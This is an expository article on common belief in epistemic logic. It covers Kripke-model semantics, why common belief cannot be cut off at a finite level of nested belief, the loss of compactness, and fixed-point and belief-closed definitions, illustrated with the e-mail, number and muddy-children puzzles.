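# Common belief in epistemic logic: the infinite hierarchy of levels, its fixed point, and its use in finite systems

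## What does it mean for a group to commonly believe something?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Much of it concerns what the members of a group, whether people or machines, believe about the world and about one another's beliefs. A group *commonly believes* a proposition when everyone in it believes the proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Game theorists use common belief to describe what players take for granted about each other, and computer scientists use it to reason about machines that must coordinate by exchanging messages.

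A group can share a belief without commonly believing it. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example about knowledge that works equally well for belief. On Monday Ann e-mails Bob that they are meeting for dinner on Sunday, and Bob reads the message that evening. Both believe that the dinner is on. Bob also believes that Ann believes it, since she wrote the message. But Ann has no sign that Bob has opened his mail, so she does not believe that he believes it.

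Bob replies on Tuesday, and Ann reads the reply that evening. She now believes that he believes the dinner is on. But Bob cannot tell whether she has seen his reply, so he does not believe that she believes that he believes it. If Ann confirms the reply and Bob reads the confirmation, he gains that belief, but Ann doesn't know whether her confirmation arrived. Each e-mail adds one level of belief about belief and leaves the next level open, whereas a phone call would have settled every level at once.

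The levels can affect what people do. In *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge, 2009), a philosopher asks a colleague to imagine driving out of the Channel Tunnel into England and meeting another car on a one-lane road. Both drivers must swerve to the left, and both may know it, but a driver who doubts that the other knows it will still go carefully. So will a driver who suspects that the other has the same doubt. Each further level of knowledge makes the drivers a little less cautious, but no level removes their caution entirely.

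Some notation makes the levels easier to handle. Write p for any proposition and number the agents in the group from 1 to n.

- B_i p: agent i believes p.
- E p: everybody believes p, that is, B_1 p and B_2 p and so on up to B_n p.
- E^k p: "everybody believes" applied k times to p. So E^1 p is E p, and E^(k+1) p is E(E^k p).
- C p: the group commonly believes p, that is, E^1 p and E^2 p and E^3 p and so on for every k from 1 upward.

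On Monday evening Ann and Bob had level 1 but not level 2, and on Tuesday evening they had level 2 but not level 3. The list for C p starts at level 1 because level 0 would be p itself, and a group can commonly believe something false.

### Worlds and arrows

The definition of C p is an infinite conjunction, but the formulas of ordinary logic are finite. Logicians therefore use models to give C p its meaning. In these models, an agent believes p when p is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

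A *Kripke model*, after the logician Saul Kripke, turns this into mathematics. It consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic facts true at each world, and for each agent i a relation R_i between worlds. The pair (w, v) belongs to R_i when agent i, in world w, considers world v possible. It helps to picture the worlds as dots and each pair as an arrow from w to v with the agent's name on it. The rule for belief is then:

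B_i p is true at w exactly when p is true at every v such that w R_i v.

The same rule covers beliefs about beliefs, such as B_j B_i p, because B_i p is itself true at some worlds and false at others.

Three worlds are enough to model Ann and Bob's situation on Monday evening. In world r, the dinner is on and Bob has read the message. In world u, the dinner is on but Bob has not read the message. In world n, there is no dinner and Ann has written nothing. The proposition p, "the dinner is on", is true at r and u and false at n.

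Ann knows her own plans but cannot see Bob's inbox, so her arrows run between r and u in both directions. Bob knows whether he has read a message, but if he has not, he cannot tell an unread message from no message, so his arrows run between u and n in both directions. Each of them also has a loop (an arrow from a world to itself) at all three worlds. The actual world is r.

| World | p | B_Ann p | B_Bob p | E p | E^2 p | C p |
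|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (dinner on, message read) | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| u (dinner on, message unread) | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| n (no dinner) | false | false | false | false | false | false |

In the row for r, E p is true because Ann and Bob both believe p. Ann's arrows from r lead to r and u, where p is true, and Bob's only arrow from r leads back to r. E^2 p is true at r only if E p is true wherever an arrow from r leads. One of Ann's arrows leads to u, where E p is false because Bob considers n possible there. So E^2 p is false at r, and therefore C p is too.

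In the same model, Ann and Bob do not commonly believe at r that the dinner is on, but they do commonly believe that Ann has an opinion on the matter. Let q be "Ann either believes that the dinner is on or believes that it is off". At r and u she believes it is on, and at n she believes it is off, so q is true at all three worlds. Since no chain of arrows can lead to a world where q is false, C q is true at r.

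### Reachable worlds

Both results follow a pattern. E p is true at a world when p is true wherever a single arrow leads, no matter whose arrow it is. E^2 p is true when E p is true after one arrow, which comes to the same as p being true after any two arrows in a row. Repeating the step gives the general rule: E^k p is true at w exactly when p is true at the end of every path of k arrows that starts at w, where the arrows of one path may belong to different agents. Now let k run through all the numbers from 1 upward. Call a world *reachable* from w if some path of one or more arrows leads there from w. Then:

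C p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world reachable from w.

Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, record this equivalence: p is commonly believed exactly when p is true at all reachable worlds, and exactly when E^k p is true for every k of at least 1. A path to a world where p is false represents a chain of doubts. In the e-mail model, such a path follows Ann's arrow from r to u and then Bob's arrow from u to n, so at r Ann considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that there is no dinner.

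Logicians usually state the rule with a single relation, so that C has a truth condition of the same form as B_i. They first take the union of all the agents' relations, which contains an arrow whenever at least one agent's relation does. The union alone gives the truth condition only for E. They then take its *transitive closure*, the smallest relation that contains the union and has an arrow from w to v whenever it has one from w to some x and one from x to v. The closure links w to v exactly when v is reachable from w. It can add arrows to the union even when every agent's own relation is already transitive. Ann's and Bob's relations are both transitive and neither has an arrow from r to n, but the closure has one because a step of Ann's followed by a step of Bob's leads from r to n.

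For a single finite model, then, we can quickly check whether C p is true by following arrows until we find no new worlds. Most of the difficulty with common belief comes from the separate question of whether a formula is true in *every* model, or in every state that a running system might reach.

### What individual agents are like

Nothing so far restricts the arrows. An agent could have no arrows from some world, and by the rule for B_i it would then believe everything there, including contradictions. Two sets of restrictions are standard, one for belief and one for knowledge.

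The usual logic of belief is called KD45, after its four principles. K is the principle that if agent i believes p and believes that p implies q, then i believes q. It holds in every Kripke model. D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the model's arrows.

- D: an agent's beliefs are consistent. The relation is *serial*: from every world the agent has at least one arrow.
- 4: an agent who believes p believes that they believe it. The relation is *transitive*: if arrows lead from w to v and from v to x, one leads from w to x.
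- 5: an agent who does not believe p believes that they do not. The relation is *Euclidean*: if arrows lead from w to v and from w to x, one leads from v to x.

Together, these conditions mean that from any world, an agent's arrows lead into one cluster of worlds, where every world has an arrow to every world in the cluster, including itself. The actual world may lie outside the cluster, in which case the agent doesn't consider it possible and may well be wrong about it.

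S5, the usual logic of knowledge, rules out false beliefs. It adds the principle T, that whatever an agent knows is true, and the matching condition that every relation is *reflexive*, meaning that it relates every world to itself. Each relation then becomes an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into separate cells, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same cell. Ann's and Bob's relations in the e-mail model satisfy S5, so although Ann and Bob lack information, neither is mistaken.

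Logicians acknowledge that these principles are idealisations. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that K implies that someone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. Principle 5 has drawn the most criticism. Lismont and Mongin object that it implies people are aware of matters on which they have no attitude at all, such as the capital of Vanuatu.

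### Common belief can be false

Common knowledge has the same construction as common belief, with knowledge in place of belief at every level. Lederman, in *Uncommon Knowledge*, sets out the two definitions one after the other, and they differ in nothing but the verb. For the logic, the whole difference lies in principle T. If a group commonly knows p, then each member knows p, so p is true. Common belief carries no such guarantee. (Treating knowledge as belief that happens to be true is a simplification, and Lismont and Mongin themselves call it philosophically objectionable. Most philosophers ask for some justification as well.)

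A group can commonly believe something false, as a variant of a well-known barbecue puzzle shows. In the original puzzle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), some of the diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but their own. The cook truthfully announces that at least one of them is messy, and promises to ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Knowledge* consider what happens if everyone is clean and the cook is joking, but the diners trust the announcement. They then commonly believe, falsely, that at least one of them is messy. Each diner sees only clean faces and concludes that their own must be the messy one, so they all reach for their napkins at once.

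With two diners, the model has four worlds: neither is messy, only Ann is, only Bob is, or both are. In the actual world, neither is. Ann sees that Bob is clean and believes the cook, so her only arrow from the actual world leads to "only Ann". In that world, Bob would see a messy Ann and could not tell "only Ann" from "both", so his arrows from there lead to those two worlds. The same holds with the names exchanged. The reachable worlds are therefore "only Ann", "only Bob" and "both". "At least one of us is messy" is true at all three, so Ann and Bob commonly believe it, even though it is false at the actual world.

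The example of the two diners also shows why it matters which closure defines C. Many texts use the *reflexive* transitive closure, which counts every world as reachable from itself by a path of no arrows and so puts level 0 back into the list. This makes no difference for knowledge, because S5 relations already link every world to itself. For belief, it would make C false in the example even though every level from 1 upward is true.

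Textbooks differ on this. A character in the dialogue by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge remarks that it would be confusing to let individual beliefs be false but require common beliefs to be true, and that seems right. In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2025) likewise uses the plain transitive closure over KD45 models to study which laws the resulting operator obeys.

### Who defined it first

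The dialogue gives an example of a false common belief about the history of the subject. Economists tend to credit the first formal analysis of common knowledge to Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), and philosophers to David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Both groups overlook the sociologist Morris Friedell. His *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969), which grew out of a 1967 technical report, studied sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks…". It used an algebra with an operator for each person, in which Ax stands for "A believes x", so the earliest mathematical treatment was already in terms of belief. The philosopher Robert Nozick had described the idea even earlier, in his 1963 doctoral dissertation, but did not develop it.

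Lewis wanted to explain how conventions, such as driving on the left, sustain themselves. His definition starts from a publicly available basis that gives people reason to form the beliefs in the infinite list, rather than from the list itself. Stephen Schiffer independently developed a similar notion in *Meaning* (1972) while analysing what speakers and hearers must grasp about each other.

Aumann defines common knowledge without a formal language. He starts from a set of states of the world and gives each of two people a partition of that set, whose cells contain the states the person cannot tell apart. The *meet* of the two partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than both. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the cell of the meet in which that state lies. In the e-mail model, Ann's cells are {r, u} and {n}, Bob's are {r} and {u, n}, and the meet's only cell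 contains all three worlds. Aumann also proved that this definition agrees with the infinite list, using a notion of reachable states almost identical to the one above. Since a person's cell always contains the true state, the framework cannot represent false beliefs.

Aumann needed the concept for a theorem that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those revised probabilities are equal. Level 1 is not enough. In one example, states 1 to 4 are equally likely, and an event occurs in states 1 and 4. One person can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, the other can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}, and the true state is 1. The first person gives the event a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but these probabilities are not common knowledge, because the second person considers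 state 3 possible, and in state 3 the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

Writers use the terms "mutual belief" and "mutual knowledge" inconsistently. Schiffer used "mutual knowledge" for the full infinite notion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it means only that each agent knows the proposition, so a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late has mutual knowledge of it, even if each student thinks that nobody else knows. Other authors call the finite stages E^k p "levels of mutual belief", while Lismont and Mongin call E p "shared belief". Using the word "level" with its number avoids the confusion.

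## Why can the levels of belief not be cut off at a fixed depth?

Common belief cannot be defined by stopping at a fixed level, say the tenth, even though a finite list would be easier to work with than an infinite one. For every level, there are situations in which it holds and the next one fails. A family of models whose worlds are arranged in a row shows this.

### A row of five worlds

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) uses a number puzzle whose model has this shape. Two players each receive a whole number from 0 to 5. They know that the two numbers are consecutive, but each sees only their own. Suppose Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 5, and let p be "neither number is 0".

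Bob can work out that Ann has 4. Ann cannot tell whether Bob has 5 or 3. If Bob had 3, he could not tell whether Ann had 4 or 2. If Ann had 2, she could not tell whether Bob had 3 or 1, and if Bob had 1, he could not tell whether Ann had 2 or 0. So there are five worlds in a row, w0 to w4. Ann has arrows in both directions between w0 and w1 and between w2 and w3. Bob has them between w1 and w2 and between w3 and w4. Each player also has a loop at every world.

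| World | Ann | Bob | p | E p | E^2 p | E^3 p | E^4 p | C p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | 4 | 5 | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| w1 | 4 | 3 | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| w2 | 2 | 3 | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| w3 | 2 | 1 | true | false | false | false | false | false |
| w4 | 0 | 1 | false | false | false | false | false | false |

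In this model, "everybody believes q" is true at a world when q is true there and at the neighbouring worlds. Each new level therefore fails at one more world than the level before it. At w0, levels 1 to 3 hold and level 4 fails, because w4 is four arrows away. Ann is holding a 4, and Bob knows it, but Ann considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that she considers it possible that he considers it possible that she has 0.

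A wider range of numbers makes the row longer. If the numbers go up to 12 and the players hold 11 and 12, levels 1 to 10 hold and level 11 fails. If they go up to 1,002 and the players hold the top two, level 1,000 holds and level 1,001 fails. For any k, if a row has k + 2 worlds and p is false only at the far end, then levels 1 to k hold at the near end and level k + 1 fails there.

The missing level can matter a great deal. *A Model for Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, analyses the better-known version of the barbecue puzzle, which has muddy children instead of messy diners and a father instead of the cook. Suppose k children have muddy foreheads. Before the father speaks, "at least one child is muddy" holds up to level k − 1 and fails at level k. Each arrow can change only one forehead, so it takes k arrows to reach the world where every child is clean.

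With eleven muddy children, then, level 10 holds, and under a definition that stopped there, it would already be common belief that at least one child is muddy. But if the father only keeps asking whether any child knows the state of their own forehead, the children will always answer "no". If he first says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, all eleven muddy children answer "yes" to his eleventh question. His statement adds level 11 and every level above it, even though it tells the children nothing new about the mud, since each could already see at least ten muddy foreheads.

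An announcement has the same effect in the number puzzle. If Ann says publicly that she does not know Bob's number, she rules out w4, where she has 0 and knows that Bob has 1. Then p is true at every world that remains, so the players commonly believe it.

### What a finite formula can express

Economists work directly with sets of worlds and, as Lismont and Mongin point out, can intersect infinitely many of them. A logician's formulas are finite, so none of them can list every level of belief. C might still be dispensable, since an infinite list can be equivalent to a short formula. This happens with a single agent, because B B p is equivalent to B p in KD45, which makes every level, and therefore C p, equivalent to B p. With two or more agents, we need an argument that no finite formula without C is equivalent to the whole list.

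The argument uses *modal depth*, the largest number of belief operators nested inside one another in a formula. For example, "B_1 q and B_2 p" has depth 1, and "B_1 (q and B_2 p)" has depth 2. The truth of a formula of depth 0 depends only on the facts at the current world. Each nested operator brings in worlds one arrow further away, so the truth of a formula of depth d depends only on worlds within d arrows of the current one.

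If we ignore the players' numbers, so that p is the only basic fact, we can compare the five-world row with a one-world model where p is true and each player has a loop. C p is true in the one-world model but false at w0 in the row. Yet any formula of depth 3 or less that does not contain C has the same truth value in both places. The truth value of such a formula at w0 depends only on worlds within three arrows of w0. p is true at all of those worlds, and in both models each player always has an arrow to follow.

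A formula equivalent to C p would therefore need a depth of at least 4. A row of six worlds raises this minimum to 5, and each further world raises it by 1. Any formula without C has some finite depth d, but a row of d + 2 worlds requires a depth of at least d + 1. So no formula built from individual belief alone can express C p. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove the same result by comparing two rows of equal length that differ only at the last world. The relations in these rows are all equivalence relations, so the result holds for common knowledge in S5 as well as for common belief in KD45.

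Bolander and colleagues use the same fact about depth in a planning algorithm that reasons only up to a chosen depth b. After each action, the algorithm replaces its current model with the smallest one that gives the same truth values to all formulas up to that depth. With b = 3, the five-world row would shrink to the single world with its loops. This much smaller model preserves the truth values of all formulas up to depth 3, but it makes C p true, although C p was false in the original row.

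Another option is to allow infinite formulas. *Models for the common knowledge logic* (2024) includes an "infinitary" language, in which the conjunction of any countable set of formulas is itself a formula. In such a language, C p can be defined as the conjunction of all the levels. But nobody can write this formula out in full or enter it into a computer symbol by symbol. Logicians more often keep their formulas finite and add C to the language as a new operator.

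### Failure of compactness

Adding C costs the logic a useful property. A logic is *compact* if a set of formulas has a model whenever every finite part of the set has one. Propositional logic is compact, and so are the usual logics of individual belief. To see that compactness fails once C is in the language, consider this infinite set:

E p, E^2 p, E^3 p, …, not C p.

The set made up of every level of belief in p and the negation of C p has no model, because C p is true wherever all the levels are. But every finite part of the set has a model. A finite part contains no level above some k, so all its formulas are true at w0, the first in a row of k + 2 worlds where p is false only at the last.

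Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, give a version of this example for common belief, using every finite chain of the form "agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes that … p" in place of the levels. An ordinary proof can use only finitely many premises, so none can derive C p from the levels. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (2025) reports the same failure of compactness for a logic of anonymous announcements.

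Lorini and Rapion also recover compactness by giving each agent a *belief base*, a stored set of formulas that the agent believes explicitly. A group has an *explicit common belief* in p when every member's base contains both p and the statement that the group has this explicit common belief. All the levels follow from this, but they can also hold without it, since the agents may not have stored the second statement. So "all levels hold, but there is no explicit common belief" has a model. The resulting logic is compact, but its operator is stronger than C and so is no longer equivalent to the infinite list of levels.

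### A bound for each model

In a single finite model, however, a finite number of levels is always enough. Suppose the model has N worlds and some path leads from w to v. If the path visits a world twice, we can cut out the part between the visits and still arrive at v. A shortest path therefore repeats no world, except that it may end where it began, so it has at most N arrows. If levels 1 to N all hold at w, then p is true at every world reachable from w, so C p is true at w. The argument relies only on the rule that level k concerns paths of k arrows, and *A Model for Knowledge* notes that this rule holds for arbitrary relations.

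Without restrictions on the arrows, all N levels may be necessary. For example, if N worlds form a ring with one-way arrows and p is false only at w, then levels 1 to N − 1 hold at w, but level N fails because the path returns to w. KD45 rules out such a ring when N is at least 2, because any world in a KD45 model that can be reached from itself has an arrow to itself. For the same reason, N − 1 levels are enough in a KD45 model with at least two worlds. In the five-world row, level 4 is therefore the last level that needs checking.

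In KD45 we also don't need to check the levels one by one, because each level implies every lower one down to level 1. To see why E E p implies E p, suppose E E p is true at w and take any arrow from w, say Ann's arrow to v. Her relation is Euclidean, and the two arrows in that condition may be the same one, so she has a loop at v. Ågotnes calls this property shift-reflexivity, since it is reflexivity one step ahead. Because E E p is true at w, E p is true at v, so p is true at every world an arrow from v reaches, including v itself. This holds for every arrow from w, so E p is true at w. The same argument does not show that E p implies p, because w itself may have no loop.

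In K, the weakest logic, which puts no conditions on the arrows, level 2 does not imply level 1. Take one agent and three worlds, w, v and u, with arrows from w to v, from v to u and from u to itself. Let p be false at v and true at u. At v the agent believes p. At w the only world it considers possible is v, so it believes that it believes p (level 2) but does not believe p (level 1).

Adding an arrow from w to u makes this relation transitive without changing the result. The relation is also serial, so principles D and 4 together are not enough to make higher levels imply lower ones. Principle 5 is enough, and so is the weaker principle that an agent who believes that it believes p believes p. Lismont and Mongin remark that game theorists seem to take this weaker principle for granted when they analyse infinite hierarchies of belief.

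The bound of N levels depends on the size of the model, and an infinite model may have no bound. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a message that arrives either at once or one second after it is sent. The sender does not know when it arrived, and the receiver does not know when it left. If it left at noon and arrived at once, the receiver considers it possible that it left a second before noon. In that case, the sender would consider it possible that it had arrived a second before noon, and the receiver would then consider it possible that it had left two seconds before noon. This sequence of possible worlds is infinite. Belief that the message left no earlier than m seconds before noon holds up to level 2m and fails at level 2m + 1, so no single level is enough for every m, even in this one model.

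Each formula also has its own bound. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that if a formula of length n has a model, it has one with at most 2^n worlds, even if the formula contains C. For a formula of length 20, that is about a million worlds, so a search for a model never needs to check more than about a million levels. Jäger, Kretz and Studer, in *Cut-free common knowledge*, use the existence of finite models to turn an infinitary proof system into a finite one. But longer formulas can need larger models, so the bound does not give one level that works for every formula.

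For any finite model, some level of belief is enough to determine whether C p is true, but no single level is enough for all finite models. Lismont and Mongin use this to defend C even for problems where agents must reason step by step, as the muddy children do. Each model of such a problem needs only the levels up to some k, but k varies between models, and C covers every k.

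## How does a fixed point replace the infinite list of levels?

There is also a way to describe common belief without a list. Ann and Bob commonly believe that the dinner is on when each of them believes two things: that the dinner is on, and that they commonly believe it. This description is circular, because common belief appears on both sides of it, but it is finite. As an equation, it is

X = E(p and X).

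X stands for an unknown proposition, which we can treat as the set of worlds where it is true. "X implies Y" then means that every world in X is also in Y, and "p and X" is the set of worlds in X where p is true. A solution to the equation is a set X that contains exactly the worlds where everybody believes "p and X". Let F be the operation that turns any X into E(p and X). A solution is then a *fixed point* of F, a set that F maps to itself.

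In a Kripke model, C p is a fixed point because it is equivalent to E(p and C p). C p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world reachable from w. These are the worlds one arrow away from w, together with all the worlds reachable from those. So C p is true at w exactly when every arrow from w leads to a world where p and C p are both true, which is what E(p and C p) means at w.

### The least and the greatest solution

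The equation X = F(X) can have more than one solution. Suppose a model has a single world, where p is true, and every agent considers that world possible. Every level of belief in p holds there, so C p is true. X can either contain the world or be empty, and both sets solve the equation. If X contains the world, everybody there believes "p and X", so F(X) contains it too. If X is empty, "p and X" is false at the only world that anyone considers possible, so nobody believes it and F(X) is empty. C p therefore corresponds to the greatest fixed point, which contains the world, and not to the least, which is empty.

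The least fixed point is also empty in every other KD45 model. Agents in these models never believe a contradiction, so F always maps the empty set to itself. If we defined common belief as the least fixed point, no group would ever commonly believe anything.

By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F has a greatest fixed point if it is *monotone*, meaning that if X implies Y, then F(X) implies F(Y). Our F is monotone because anyone who believes "p and X" also believes what follows from it. The proof constructs the greatest fixed point, G, as the union of all sets X that imply F(X).

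1. Each X in the collection implies G, so F(X) implies F(G). Since X implies F(X), X also implies F(G). This holds for every X in the collection, so G implies F(G).
2. Apply F to both sides: F(G) implies F(F(G)). So F(G) belongs to the collection itself, and therefore implies G.
3. G and F(G) imply each other, so they are equal and G is a fixed point. Every other fixed point belongs to the collection, so G is the greatest.

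The proof also gives a quick way to establish common belief. If a single set X is contained in F(X), then X is also contained in G, so the group commonly believes p at every world in X. The induction rule of epistemic logic is based on this fact.

We can also approach G from above by starting with the set of all worlds and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives E p, the second gives E(p and E p), and the third gives E(p and E(p and E p)). Because F is monotone, each set lies inside the one before it, and no step removes a world that belongs to a fixed point. Once a step changes nothing, we have the greatest fixed point.

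In the five-world row from the number puzzle, p ("neither number is 0") is false only at w4. The first step leaves w0, w1 and w2, the second leaves w0 and w1, the third leaves only w0, and the fourth leaves no worlds, so p is not common belief at any world. If Ann's public statement has ruled out w4, the first step removes nothing, and p is common belief at all four remaining worlds.

The two diners who trust the joking cook show why p belongs inside the E. At all four of their worlds, both diners believe p, that at least one of them is messy. The first step therefore removes no worlds, and the greatest fixed point includes the actual world, where both are clean. In *The Geometry of Knowledge* (2004), van Benthem and Sarenac write about knowledge and use the equation X = (p and E X) instead. The two equations have the same greatest solution for knowledge, but theirs would remove the actual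 world when applied to the diners' false belief, because p is false there.

Least fixed points describe how common belief fails. The group fails to commonly believe p at w when some arrow from w leads to a world where p is false, or to a world where the group fails to commonly believe p. If we start from the empty set, the first step adds the worlds one arrow away from a world where p is false, the second adds those two arrows away, and so on. Every world added this way has a finite path of arrows to a world where p is false. The group commonly believes p at exactly the worlds with no such path, so we can find them by starting with all worlds and discarding those that fail.

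### Why the definitions agree in Kripke models

In a Kripke model, the greatest fixed point G, the infinite list of levels and the reachability rule give the same set of worlds. Lismont and Mongin (1995) prove in *Belief closure* that the list and the fixed point are equivalent, and their argument extends easily to the reachability rule.

1. *From the fixed point to the list.* Since G = E(p and G), everybody believes p at every world in G, so level 1 holds throughout G. Everybody also believes G there. If level k holds throughout G, then everybody in G believes that level k holds, which is level k + 1. So every level holds throughout G.
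2. *From the list to reachability.* By the earlier rule about paths of k arrows, all levels hold at w exactly when p is true at every reachable world.
3. *From reachability back to the fixed point.* Let L be the set of worlds from which only p-worlds are reachable. By step 2, these are the worlds where all levels hold. At any world in L, everybody believes p, everybody believes E p, everybody believes E^2 p, and so on. Therefore everybody believes the infinite conjunction "p and E p and E^2 p and …", which is the same set of worlds as "p and L". So L implies F(L), and L lies inside G.

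The "therefore" in step 3 requires E to distribute over infinite conjunctions, which means that agents who believe each of infinitely many propositions must also believe their conjunction. Kripke models guarantee this because an agent believes whatever is true at every world its arrows reach. If each proposition is true at all of those worlds, so is their conjunction. Step 1 needs only monotonicity.

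The same property limits how long the iteration from above can last. In an infinite model, the iteration may not stop after any finite number of steps. For example, in a row of worlds that starts with one where p is false and continues forever, each step removes another world and leaves infinitely many. But every world disappears at some step, so the intersection of all the steps is empty, and applying F again changes nothing. Van Benthem and Sarenac state the general fact that, for common knowledge in a Kripke model, nothing changes after the intersection of the finite steps. Other fixed points can take longer to reach, such as their example of the set of worlds from which no infinite path starts.

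The equivalence also holds for an infinite group of agents. Halpern and Shore (2018), in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*, study such groups because some applications, such as software agents on the web, set no upper limit on the number of agents. They define common knowledge by the list of levels, and it is still equivalent to truth at every reachable world. But no finite formula can list the beliefs of infinitely many agents, so E p can no longer abbreviate such a list and needs its own axioms.

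### Belief-closed propositions

Whenever an ambulance drives past with its siren on, everyone in the street believes that it is there. Lismont and Mongin use an example like this to argue that some events are common belief simply because of the kind of event they are, without anyone having to work through the levels one at a time.

Their later paper uses this idea to define common belief. A proposition is *belief-closed* if everybody believes it at every world where it is true. A group commonly believes p at w when some belief-closed proposition Q implies p and everybody believes Q at w. In a Kripke model, a belief-closed proposition is a set of worlds that no arrow leaves.

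For the diners, "at least one of us is messy" is belief-closed. Both of them believe it at the actual world, so they commonly believe it, even though it is false there. The definition requires everybody to believe Q but does not require Q to be true. In the five-world row, arrows connect each world to its neighbours, so the only belief-closed sets are the whole row and the empty set. The whole row does not imply p, and nobody believes the empty set, so again there is no common belief in p.

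This definition always agrees with the greatest fixed point G, and the proof uses only monotonicity. Suppose Q is belief-closed and implies p. Then Q implies "p and E Q", so E Q implies E(p and E Q), which is F(E Q). By the Knaster–Tarski argument, E Q lies inside G. Conversely, let Q be "p and G". Then E Q is F(G), which equals G. Since Q implies G, it also implies E Q, so Q is belief-closed, and everybody believes Q throughout G.

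Economists reached the same idea through Aumann's partitions. An event is *self-evident* if everybody knows it whenever it occurs, which means that each person's cells lie either entirely inside the event or entirely outside it. The smallest self-evident event occurring at the true state is the cell of the meet that contains that state. Under Aumann's definition, p is therefore common knowledge when a self-evident event that implies p has occurred. In the e-mail model, the only self-evident event that occurs is the whole set {r, u, n}, and it does not imply that the dinner is on.

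Lismont and Mongin trace the idea through other works in game theory. Monderer and Samet (1989) write of "evidently known" events, and Mertens and Zamir (1985) use "belief subspaces", events to which everyone assigns probability 1 wherever they occur. Lismont and Mongin grant that the infinite list is closer to the basic intuition about common belief, but they find fixed-point definitions easier to handle and conceptually richer. One of their reasons is that if a group commonly believes p, everybody in it should also believe that it does, without a further hierarchy of levels. This follows directly from the equation X = E(p and X), but it has to be proved for the infinite list.

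### When beliefs do not combine

That proof can fail if someone can believe two propositions separately without believing their conjunction. KD45 rules this out, but it happens easily when belief means a high enough probability. Lismont and Mongin therefore also study *neighbourhood models*, which replace the arrows with a collection of the propositions each agent believes at each world. The only condition is monotonicity, meaning that an agent who believes X also believes whatever X implies. Lismont and Mongin consider this a more natural picture of belief than Kripke's because they find it unclear what it means for a world to be possible from an agent's point of view.

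A small example shows the difference. Suppose Ann and Bob believe whatever they consider at least 2/3 likely. A friend has invited them both to dinner, and p is "the dinner is on". There are four possible cases, and Ann's probabilities for them don't depend on which one is actual. When Bob is sure the dinner is on, he is certain of the first case, and when he is sure it is off, he is certain of the fourth.

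| Case | Ann's probability | p | E p | E^2 p | E(p and E p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dinner on, Bob sure it is on | 1/3 | true | true | true | false |
| 2. Dinner on, Bob sure it is off | 1/3 | true | false | false | false |
| 3. Dinner off, Bob sure it is on | 1/3 | false | true | true | false |
| 4. Dinner off, Bob sure it is off | 0 | false | false | false | false |

Ann believes p, because p is true in cases 1 and 2, which together have probability 2/3. She also believes E p, which is true in cases 1 and 3. But p and E p are both true only in case 1, which she gives probability 1/3, so she does not believe "p and E p".

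E^2 p and every later level are true in the same cases as E p, so the whole infinite list holds in case 1. The iteration from above leaves cases 1 and 3 after the first step and nothing after the second, so the greatest fixed point is empty. The list and the fixed point therefore differ, even though the model has only four worlds.

The fixed point is more useful when a single decision depends on both propositions. If Ann wants to go only if the dinner is on and Bob expects it too, she should expect both to be true only one time in three, no matter how many levels of the list hold.

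By contrast, p is common belief in case 1 under Monderer and Samet's definition. They require an evident event that has occurred and that implies E p, and "Bob is sure that the dinner is on" is such an event. Lismont and Mongin require the evident event to imply p. In effect, Monderer and Samet's definition uses the weaker equation X = (E p and E X), which never requires anyone to combine two beliefs.

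### Past every finite level

We can strengthen the list to E p, E(p and E p), E(p and E(p and E p)) and so on. Lismont (1995), in *Common Knowledge: Relating anti-founded situation semantics to modal logic neighbourhood semantics*, considers this the right list for agents who might not combine their beliefs, but he proves that in some models it is still weaker than the fixed point.

His example has a world for every real number from −2 to 2. All agents have the same beliefs, and p is a tautology, so it is true at every world. The agents believe a set of worlds at the worlds between two points, which are found by moving the set's lowest and highest points inwards, each halfway to the next whole number. They therefore believe p only at the worlds from −1.5 to 1.5. They believe that they believe p only from −1.25 to 1.25, and the next level holds only from −1.125 to 1.125.

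The steps approach −1 and 1 without passing them, so the set of worlds where all the finite steps hold runs from −1 to 1, inclusive. But the next whole number inwards from either end is now 0, so the agents believe they are in this set only at worlds from −0.5 to 0.5. At world 1, every member of the list is true, but the agents do not believe that every member is true. If we defined C p by the list, C p would be true at world 1 and E(p and C p) would be false there.

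To reach the fixed point, we have to continue from the intersection. The set of remaining worlds now shrinks towards 0. After a second infinite run of steps, only world 0 is left, and one more step removes it. No worlds remain, so the group doesn't commonly believe even a tautology at any world in this model.

*Ordinals* continue the count of steps past the finite numbers, with ω after all of them, then ω + 1, and so on. Lismont and Mongin prove that the iteration can last for any ordinal number of steps. The worlds in their models are ordinals, and an agent believes a set at exactly the worlds that come after the set's first member. Each step removes the earliest remaining world, so a longer sequence of worlds takes more steps. In every model the iteration stops at some ordinal, but no ordinal is large enough for all models, just as no finite level is large enough for all finite Kripke models.

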